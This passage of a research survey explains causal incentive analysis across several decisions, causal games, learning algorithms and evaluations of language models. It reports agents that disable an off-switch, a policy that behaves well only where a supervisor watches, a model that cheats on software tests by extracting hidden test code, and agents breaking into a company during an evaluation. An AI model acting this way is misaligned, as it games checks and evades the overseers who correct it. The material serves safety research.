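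A designer may therefore need two causal models, one of how the world works and one of how applicants think it works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) analyses classifiers for people who may not fully understand the causal graph or the classifier, and reports no known earlier work on strategic classification that combined the two. People may also get their causal beliefs from a machine. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) considers applicants who ask a language model how to improve their chances, and compares its suggestions with the responses that the standard models predict. Evidence about real applicants is scarcer. Ambuehl and colleagues report that economists' work on the consequences of mistaken causal models is still largely theoretical, while cognitive scientists have mostly studied how people learn the correct structure.

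## Several decisions and several agents

The theorems on information, response and control assume one agent that makes one decision. But a recommender chooses posts many times a day, and a bank or a university deals with people who react to its policy. The proofs can fail in these settings because a later decision can make up for something an earlier one failed to do, or because other agents may change their behaviour when a system gains information or control.

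The completeness proof for value of information builds a model where a decision has to match a coin. Suppose instead that a system makes two decisions, both observe the coin, and only the second affects utility directly. The first decision could copy the coin and the second could copy the first. But the second can also copy the coin directly, so observing the coin at the first decision adds no utility.

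*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* repairs the proof by giving the later decision a task that depends on the earlier one. A simplified version adds two coins, numbered 1 and 2, and the first decision selects which of them the system will see. The second decision names one of these two coins and states its value. The system earns one point if the value is right. It earns another if it names coin 1 when the original coin shows heads, or coin 2 when the original coin shows tails.

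If the first decision observes the original coin, it can always reveal the coin that the system needs to name, and the system earns 2. Without that observation, it reveals the wrong coin half of the time. When that happens, the system does best by naming the right coin and guessing its value, which earns 1.5 on average. The overall average without the observation is 1.75, so observing the original coin at the first decision adds 0.25.

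### Two workarounds

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision analysis when there are several decisions. An analyst can study one decision and assume that all the others follow fixed policies, or treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

Carey illustrates incentives over several decisions with the task of opening a combination lock. For example, a lock might have two dials and open at 4 and 7. If the policy for the second dial always chooses 0, no setting of the first dial opens the lock, so the first decision has no instrumental control incentive on its dial. If the policy for the second dial always chooses 7, the incentive exists. The result of the first workaround therefore depends on which policies the analyst holds fixed.

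Treating both settings as one decision avoids this problem, and the analysis finds an incentive on each dial, but it no longer links an incentive to a particular decision. For the chatbot that can manipulate its user before receiving a shutdown request, the combined analysis finds an incentive to influence the request but does not show that it belongs to the earlier conversation rather than the later decision about whether to obey. Combining decisions also fails when there are several agents, because they do not choose their policies together to maximise one utility.

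Holding the other policies fixed works well for response incentives, which concern changes that happen after every policy is in place. The other concepts involve a different environment, in which the system has an extra observation or more control. Other policies would often adapt to that environment, so holding them fixed can give the wrong answer.

### Sufficient recall

There is now an exact criterion for value of information when one agent makes several decisions, provided that the diagram has sufficient recall. Sufficient recall means that the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it used for earlier ones.

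A hypothetical traveller sees whether a bridge is open and marks a card with a tick or a cross. Later, the traveller has forgotten whether the bridge was open and chooses a route from the card. If a tick meant "open", the best rule is to take the bridge after a tick, but if it meant "closed", the best rule is the opposite. The causal diagram of these two decisions lacks sufficient recall. Adding a memory of the bridge's state restores it, because the traveller then doesn't need to know what the tick meant.

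To test for sufficient recall, an analyst adds a node $\Pi_j$ for the rule behind each decision $D_j$, with an arrow from the rule to the decision. The diagram has sufficient recall if the decisions can be put in an order such that, for every $i$,

$$\Pi_1, \ldots, \Pi_{i-1} \perp \mathbf{U}^{D_i} \mid D_i, \mathbf{Pa}^{D_i},$$

where $\mathbf{U}^{D_i}$ contains the utilities that $D_i$ can affect and $\mathbf{Pa}^{D_i}$ its observations. An agent that remembers all its earlier observations and decisions always meets this condition. An agent that forgets some of them may meet it too.

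To apply the criterion for value of information, the analyst removes one nonrequisite information link from the diagram and checks the remaining links again, because removing one link can make another nonrequisite. This continues until every remaining link is requisite. An ordinary variable $X$ can have value of information for a decision $D$ if and only if the link from $X$ to $D$ remains. If the original diagram has no such link, the analyst adds it before removing any links, and the enlarged diagram must also have sufficient recall.

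The theorem does not cover the memory of a past decision. For example, suppose a driver parks twice a day and pays a fine unless he parks on the same side of the street both times. The link from the first choice to the second is requisite, but remembering the first choice has no value, because the driver can avoid the fine by always parking on the left.

The 2022 paper applies its criterion to a robot that receives suggested actions from a person over several steps. The suggestions can have value of information because they may reveal what the person wants. But the analysis still uses the first workaround for the second agent, by assuming that the person's policy is already fixed.

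Without sufficient recall, no complete criterion is known. Carey's thesis shows that observations can be material in many of the diagrams where the strongest existing test could not rule this out, but the remaining cases are open. The thesis proves complete criteria for response, instrumental control and impact incentives only in the single-decision case. The 2022 paper leaves value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives over several decisions to future work.

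### Composing models of long decision problems

Longer sequences of decisions are also harder to model and solve. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the SCIM so that modellers can build a large model from smaller ones. Its structural causal decision model can restrict the options available to a decision. It can also leave some starting variables open, with no function or probability distribution, so that another model can supply their values.

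In an introductory example, a consumer lives for two periods and decides how much to spend in each. Savings from the first period earn interest and add to the budget for the second, and they are the only link between the periods. A modeller can therefore work out the best spending in the second period for every possible budget, then use the results to choose spending in the first. This replaces a joint search over both amounts with two simpler problems.

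A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time and adds a variable for how much the agent discounts future utility. The discount can change from one period to the next, as it does in some economic models of saving. Benthall and Lujan show that these processes can represent more situations than partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard models of agents that act repeatedly without seeing the full state of their environment. The standard models assume that an agent forms its beliefs rationally. Structural causal decision processes can also model how an agent forms memories, so the agent can weigh the benefits of remembering something against the drawbacks.

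So far, the definitions cover only a single agent. Benthall and Lujan plan to extend them to several.

### Games with causal arrows

In the early 2000s, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams to represent and solve games. Each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) requires all the arrows to be causal and defines structural causal games, which extend the SCIM to several agents. In these games, every variable has a random term, and every variable except the decisions has a fixed function.

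With several agents, the best policy for one usually depends on the policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, so the effect of an intervention may depend on which equilibrium the agents reach.

Hammond and colleagues use the example of a worker who wants a job at a firm. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and the firm can see only whether the worker went to university. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard-working worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working one.

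In one equilibrium, no worker goes to university and the firm hires everyone without a degree. The firm's rule for graduates then does not affect its payoff, so the rule may be to reject them all. Suppose a government now sends workers to university, either choosing them by lottery or sending everyone. The effect depends on whether the firm learns of the change before it chooses its rule. The table shows the worker's average utility, calculated from the payoffs above.

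| Who goes to university | Firm keeps its old rule | Firm chooses a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 |
| Half of workers, by lottery | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Everyone | −1.5 | 3.5 |

A firm that knows about the lottery hires everyone, because it knows that a degree is not evidence of a worker's temperament. If the firm does not know about the lottery, it continues to reject graduates.

#### Mechanised graphs

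An ordinary influence diagram does not distinguish between the two columns of this table. Hammond and colleagues therefore add a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism is the rule the agent chooses if the variable is a decision, and otherwise the function or probabilities that determine its value. An arrow from a mechanism to a rule means that the agent might choose a different rule if the mechanism changed.

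In the hiring game, the firm's best rule depends on the worker's rule and vice versa, so arrows run both ways between the two rules. Cycles are allowed among mechanisms, though still not among the original variables.

A post-policy intervention changes a variable after the agents have chosen their rules, as when a worker is sent to university without the firm's knowledge. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, which can then affect other agents' rules. Announcing the lottery in advance replaces the worker's rule, and the firm responds by changing its own. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions before choosing its rules.

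### When more information makes an agent worse off

A single agent can never lose by receiving a free observation, because it can ignore what it observes. In a game, an observation can harm the agent that receives it if other agents know about it. Everitt and colleagues note, for example, that an adversary may behave more cautiously.

In an invented example of used-car sales, half the cars are good and half are bad. A good car is worth 8 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a bad car is worth 0 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. The price is always 5. The seller decides whether to offer a car, and the buyer, who can't judge its quality, decides whether to accept.

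| What the seller knows | Cars sold | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about quality | All | 1 | 1 |
| Quality, without the buyer's knowledge | Bad cars only | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Quality, with the buyer's knowledge | None | 0 | 0 |

A seller who knows nothing about quality is willing to sell any car, because the average car is worth 4 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. A seller who can recognise a good car keeps it. A buyer who realises this will refuse every offer, because any car on offer is worth only 2.

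An analyst who holds the buyer's policy fixed would conclude that information about quality is worth 1.5 to the seller. If the buyer can adapt, having the information leaves the seller 1 worse off. The buyer would have no reason to believe a promise to ignore the information, since the seller would lose 3 by selling a good car for 5.

### The actor and the critic

Several agents can also exist inside what looks like a single system. Actor–critic methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, divide a learning system into two components. The critic predicts the reward $R$ of each possible action. The actor then chooses the action $A$ with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$, and the critic's utility is higher the closer this prediction is to the actual reward:

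$$W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

Suppose the recommender's critic has learned that neutral posts have a click rate of 0.50 and polarising posts 0.80, so its actor shows polarising posts. These posts change users' opinions, which affect clicks, but neither opinions nor clicks affect the critic's prediction for the present post, so no directed path leads from the actor's decision through opinion to the actor's utility. The actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on opinion under the single-agent criterion.

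But if agitated users came to click on polarising posts only 45 per cent of the time, the critic would lower its prediction to 0.45, and the actor would switch to neutral posts. The actor behaves as if it were using opinions to get clicks, because the critic's predictions reflect how opinions affect clicks. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism for opinions to the critic's rule, and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule. No arrow runs directly from the mechanism for opinions to the actor's rule.

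Paul Christiano, whose Q-learning example raises a similar problem, cited an actor–critic system in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reply that the mistake is to use a single-agent diagram for a system with two agents. They also describe a less detailed diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent whose utility is the actual reward. This diagram has a path from the action through opinion to utility, so it admits the expected incentive. For the detailed diagram, they say researchers still need a concept of incentive that captures the joint influence of both components.

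### Discovering agents by experiment

The actor–critic case shows that the analysis can go wrong before anyone applies a theorem if the diagram misidentifies the agents. Kenton and colleagues propose a definition that experiments can test, in which an agent is a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose other prices if customers reacted differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

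Whether something is an agent under this definition sometimes depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

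Their main example is a mouse on ice with one square to its left and another to its right. The mouse reaches the square it chooses 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by choosing right and 30 per cent by choosing left. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will choose left.

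The discovery procedure has three steps.

1. The experimenter holds all variables and mechanisms fixed except two, changes one of these, and observes whether the other changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow. Repeating this for every pair gives the mechanised graph.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, the experimenter runs two further tests. One cuts off everything the first mechanism's variable affects, and checks that the second mechanism still responds. The other cuts off everything the second mechanism's variable affects, and checks that the response disappears.
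3. If an arrow passes both tests, its first variable is a utility and its second is a decision. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect, directly or through one another, belong to the same agent.

The mouse changes its rule when the ice becomes more slippery, but only if its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is just a means. The mouse also responds to changes in how it gets the cheese, as long as its choice affects its position. The procedure therefore labels getting the cheese as the utility and the choice of direction as the decision.

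Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every change, always break ties in the same way, and have time to learn about each change to a mechanism. Experimenters must also be able to replace any variable's function with any other, which is much easier in a software simulation than in a school system.

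The theorem also requires each agent's decisions and utilities to be connected to one another and separate from those of other agents. When a person and a robot share a utility, the procedure wrongly identifies them as one agent. It can miss an agent if the agent's decision affects only someone else's utility. If a model leaves out the real utility but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities.

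#### When the single-decision analysis is reliable

Mechanised graphs also reveal a gap in the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks so that it has no incentive to change opinions. If the company trains the prediction model on data from past users, its predictions depend on how those users reacted to earlier recommendations. Suppose polarising posts stopped agitating people, and the click rate for these posts fell from 0.80 to 0.40. A retrained model would predict fewer clicks for them, and the recommender would stop showing them.

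The recommender's policy therefore adapts to how its posts change opinions, which Kenton and colleagues regard as evidence of goal-directed influence. They suggest the original proposal was probably intended for predictions from a different source, but the influence diagram is the same in both cases. Only the mechanised graph shows the arrow from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks.

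Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical analysis is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions. Everitt and colleagues give a more general condition for using a single-decision criterion, which is that no other mechanism adapts to the intervention. The used-car sale fails this test because the buyer's rule adapts to what the seller knows. The grade predictor passes if families ignore it, but fails if they start choosing schools to raise their children's predicted grades.

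## Whether trained systems act on the incentives

The graphical criteria describe optimal policies, but training may not produce an optimal policy. A recommender might never learn that agitated users click more, or its learning rule might not account for anything after the first click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) therefore distinguishes three stages. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, and this is the only stage an influence diagram helps with. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

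Krueger and his co-authors asked which learning algorithms would take advantage of being able to change the data they later receive, an effect they call auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users, or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict. Research on performative prediction examines the same feedback.

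### Short-sighted learners and long-sighted selection

One test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the present reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

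They then added population-based training, a common method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the copies' settings. The rewards stayed the same, but many learners now cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent. Population-based training could select learners for the effects of earlier choices, even though each learner's own training ignored those effects.

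Cooperation also appeared without any outer process. Q-learning, set to consider only the present reward, continued to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly earns −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperation looks better than it is. The error comes from treating observations as interventions, because the learner's estimates do not hold the previous choice fixed.

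A prediction task gave similar results. If the learner predicted more than 0.5 for a random number whose average was zero, a second number became perfectly predictable at the next step. That prediction raised the learner's expected squared error at the current step by at least 0.25. Learners did not sacrifice current accuracy in this way under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training.

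The researchers also built a simulated news recommender. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did, and it changed the audience and its interests faster. When recommenders of the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy and less change below it. The researchers designed the simulation so that the audience would shift under either method.

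Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests. It did not work in the recommender simulation, and they concluded that other remedies were needed there.

A diagram whose only utility is the present reward correctly describes the inner learner but omits the process that selects among learners. Developers are part of that process when they tune settings or choose between finished models by long-run results. Such selection could remove the protection that MONA gets from short-sighted training.

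### When a supervisor overrides the action

The details of a learning rule also matter when a person can override an agent's actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action sometimes differs from the one carried out, because a supervisor blocks it or the agent has damaged itself.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action, but they differ in which next action they assume. Evolution strategies instead try variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

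The experiments tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off-switch. In the other, drinking a bottle of whisky earns a small reward but makes many later actions random, so the agent takes longer to reach its goal.

| Algorithm | Next action it assumes | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
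|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one its policy chooses | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that takes place after any override | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms behaved well in both the off-switch world and the whisky world. Those that ignored overrides left the off-switch alone but also ignored the effects of drinking. A designer can get good behavior in both by treating drunkenness as part of the environment. Q-learning then learns from the action it chose instead of the random one that drunkenness caused, and it avoids the whisky.

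Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode its actions, provided it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The diagram that predicts Q-learning's behaviour therefore has no path from the supervisor's override to the reward, even though that path exists in the real world. The incentive criteria still apply, but to the causal structure that the algorithm assumes.

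A third environment shows what an algorithm can learn if it does take oversight into account. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but a tenth of the time it gets the other one. In the simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In the real task, these earn 2 and 3. Before the real task, a supervisor checks whether the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

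| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose the real task would score 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only in the simulation, where the supervisor was watching. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because their failed attempts alert the supervisor to the flaw.

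These environments are tiny, and the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every action in every state. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that developers increasingly train language-model agents with outcome rewards, which depend on whether an attempt succeeds. Like evolution strategies, this training can reinforce anything that led to success, including evading a supervisor, so it would be unsafe to assume that these agents ignore oversight as Q-learning does.

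### What an adaptable system must have learned

To exploit a causal path deliberately, a system needs some information about that path. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that some capable systems must have this information, whatever their design.

For example, suppose a weather forecaster earns 1 for each correct prediction of rain or no rain. Experimenters who can control the weather announce that they will force rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. The best policy is to predict rain when its total probability exceeds one half. If the forecaster switches to predicting rain at $q = 0.375$, its behaviour implies that the probability of rain without intervention is 20 per cent, because $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$.

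Next, the experimenters also force the sky to be cloudy, and the switch moves to $q = 1/6$, which implies that clouds raise the probability of rain to 40 per cent. If the experimenters force a barometer to show low pressure instead, the switch stays at 0.375, even though low readings and rain normally occur together. An observer who sees only the forecasts can therefore work out that clouds cause rain and barometer readings do not.

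The theorem generalises this method. It makes three main assumptions.

1. The decision does not affect utility by changing the environment.
2. The best policy depends on the probabilities of the environment's variables.
3. The system makes the best decision after any local intervention on those variables, or any random mixture of such interventions. It knows what has changed but does not retrain.

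A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms its value without reference to other variables. Under these assumptions, one can infer from the system's policies the causal graph and the probabilities of all the direct and indirect causes of utility. The exceptions are finely tuned models, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of an outcome but not its average.

If the system falls slightly short of the best possible utility, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The model's possible error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and it may lack weak causal arrows. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any objective that depends on the same variables. A system that met these conditions for one objective would therefore have the information it needs to pursue others.

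The first assumption excludes the recommender, because its posts affect clicks by changing users' opinions. The grade predictor meets the assumption, because a prediction does not change the grade. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to decisions that influence the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that can pursue many goals. However, it also shows that an optimal agent concerned only with the next step need not learn how its actions change the environment.

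The third assumption is very strong. Good predictions for one university's applicants do not establish that a grade predictor would adapt to every possible change in schools, education and grades. The theorem also does not establish that training can produce a system that would. If the training data are consistent with an arrow pointing either way, no learning algorithm can work out its direction from those data alone.

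### What behaviour does not reveal

Developers who observe a system only in its training environment may be unable to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a system maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of every decision in training. They call such a system grounded.

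The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. The two causal models below predict the same results in training, including the relationship between recovery and blood pressure. Their predictions differ when patients also take a drug that holds blood pressure at one level. The percentages follow from the functions in the paper.

| Recovery rate | First treatment | Second treatment |
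|---|---|---|
| In training, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% |

For patients on the drug, a system with the first model would choose the second treatment, and a system with the second model would choose the first treatment. The training data doesn't show which model the system has.

The paper gives an exact test for when an observer can rule out at least one decision after a known intervention. Data from several environments and reasonable assumptions about the causal graph make the test more informative. But the observer cannot rule out any decision if the system knows only that some mechanism has changed, not how it changed. The observer also learns nothing if the system has adopted a different objective from the one in the data and no assumption connects the two.

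One of the theorems concerns whether a system's decisions are fair according to its own model, meaning that the same decision would bring the same expected utility if the person belonged to a different group. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and a decision has an average utility of 0.7 for applicants from one group with a given record. Under the system's model, changing their group could change that average by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Because the range always includes zero, behaviour alone can never prove that the decisions are unfair according to the system's model, and the range is too wide to show that they are fair.

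An auditor can still test whether a system's decision changes, for example by changing an applicant's name and comparing the two decisions. This requires no knowledge of the system's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues ask what the system believes about the consequences of a fixed decision, whereas counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues defined it, compares decisions.

### Measuring goal-directedness

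Incentive analysis predicts behaviour best when a system makes full use of its abilities to reach its goal. Researchers have tried to measure how far language models do this.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies how well a system's actions can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. For each possible level of expected utility, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it. It then compares the system's behaviour with whichever of these policies predicts it best. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success.

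This kind of measure can confuse a lack of effort with a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Their measure uses three average scores on a task. $S$ is the model's own score, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the score of a policy that acts at random, and $S_{\text{able}}$ is the best score that the model's abilities would allow. Goal-directedness is then

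$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{able}} - S_{\text{random}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres and the model, given its accuracy at measuring, could reach 17. If its towers average 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random pairs, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. The researchers estimate the height the model could reach by separately testing how accurately it measures single blocks.

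Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with up to five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it went ahead after measuring each one once.

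Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Models ranked similarly for goal-directedness across tasks, but this ranking differed from their ranking by performance. For example, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan one. Encouraging prompts improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but not to the level of its measured abilities.

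Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues also point out that training may have given the tested models other goals, such as keeping answers short, that conflict with careful measurement. A model might then score low on the stated task because it was pursuing another goal.

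#### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in small mazes that it could see in full. It chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to how a particular maze looked.

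When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

In the diagram for the maze with a door, a path leads from the model's moves through possession of the key to the goal, so an instrumental control incentive on the key is possible. Removing the door removes that path, and the criterion correctly rules out the incentive. The model sometimes fetched the key anyway. The criterion's guarantee covers only what the objective rewards, not habits a model acquired elsewhere.

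Arghal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and used them to recover a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence could help to distinguish a mistaken belief about the maze from a failure to pursue the goal, which is often impossible from behaviour alone.

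### Cheating for a higher score

Newer models provide clearer evidence of behaviour that raises a score in unintended ways. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for a reliable estimate. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

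| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, so the estimate depends mainly on how the evaluator treats cheating. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

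In the diagram for a software task, the model's actions can affect the score along two paths, one through a working program and the other through knowledge of the hidden tests. The second path allows for an instrumental control incentive on that knowledge, much as the agent on the grid could gain by changing its reward parameters. The incentive depends on how difficult the task is, because a model that was certain to solve it would gain nothing from knowing the tests.

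This analysis shows that cheating raises the score, but it does not fully explain why the model cheats in METR's tests, because METR measures finished models and does not train them on the results. A plausible explanation is that earlier training rewarded high scores in similar environments, some of which had similar faults, but METR's evaluation does not test this. METR also notes that the prompt and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

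METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. A later model that cheated less might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. In Langlois and Everitt's simulated oversight test, only the policy that behaved well when the supervisor looked managed to exploit the real task.

### Identical applications with different names

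For fairness, the closest equivalent to these tests is an audit that changes only the name on an application. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares pairs of job candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. It tests 14 language models on race, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model, and 13 on gender, with 48,048 pairs. The models range from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier systems.

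Only one model favoured names typical of White applicants, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured names typical of Black applicants tended to favour women's names too. By contrast, human employers in the best-known experiments more often invited applicants with White-sounding names to interview.

Other results suggest that names often make little difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of decisions about hiring, lending and the urgency of medical cases. They planned 36 comparisons in advance, each between applications that differed only in the name. None showed a significant effect after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, a 5 per cent threshold would produce about two false positives in 36 tests even if names had no effect. Asking the models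 to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

These results show no consistent bias against one group. A gap found with one question may disappear with another, and a null result does not prove that there is no effect. The cue used to indicate a group also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the direction of the apparent bias could depend on the cue. Other researchers found that models made racist decisions when dialect was the only cue. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to any conclusion about race that an auditor draws from names.

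### Rewarded and inherited behaviour

A model that can't solve a task can improve its score by reading hidden tests, so an objective based on that score rewards reading them. A model's response to names is harder to explain this way. Suppose an employer wants to predict job performance, and a candidate's name adds no information once the rest of the application is known. The name is then a nonrequisite observation, and some optimal policy ignores it. If a model still treats candidates differently when only their names differ, the employer's objective does not explain why.

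An earlier objective may explain this. Language models first learn to predict text that people have written. If that text links certain names with certain jobs or judgements, a model predicts it better by using the names. Relative to this first objective, names are requisite and the model has an incentive to respond to them, as in the case of the insurer whose accident records were biased. Incentive analysis can therefore explain how a model acquired the association, but the employer's objective does not explain why it remains.

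The audit results also do not fit the idea that the models simply copied human hiring decisions, since most of the models did not favour White-sounding names as human employers had. Later training may have reduced or reversed this preference, or the models may have learned a different one from other text. The audits tested only finished models, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

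*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* follows a behaviour through both stages of training in a task where an agent must decide whether to switch from a familiar action after it fails. Before reinforcement learning, the model switched about as often as its training data implied. Reinforcement learning then moved its choices towards the optimal policy, making switching more common where it was beneficial and less common elsewhere. But when the researchers made switching rare in the original data, reinforcement learning made it even rarer, despite its value.

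Whether a model learns to exploit a faulty score may depend on its earlier training in the same way. Suppose that training consists of 10,000 attempts at a task. A model that tries to read the hidden tests once in every 100 attempts will do so about 100 times, which gives training many examples to reinforce. A model that tries it once in a million attempts has only about a 1 per cent chance of doing so during training. Both models have the same diagram and the same incentive, but only the first is likely to learn to cheat.

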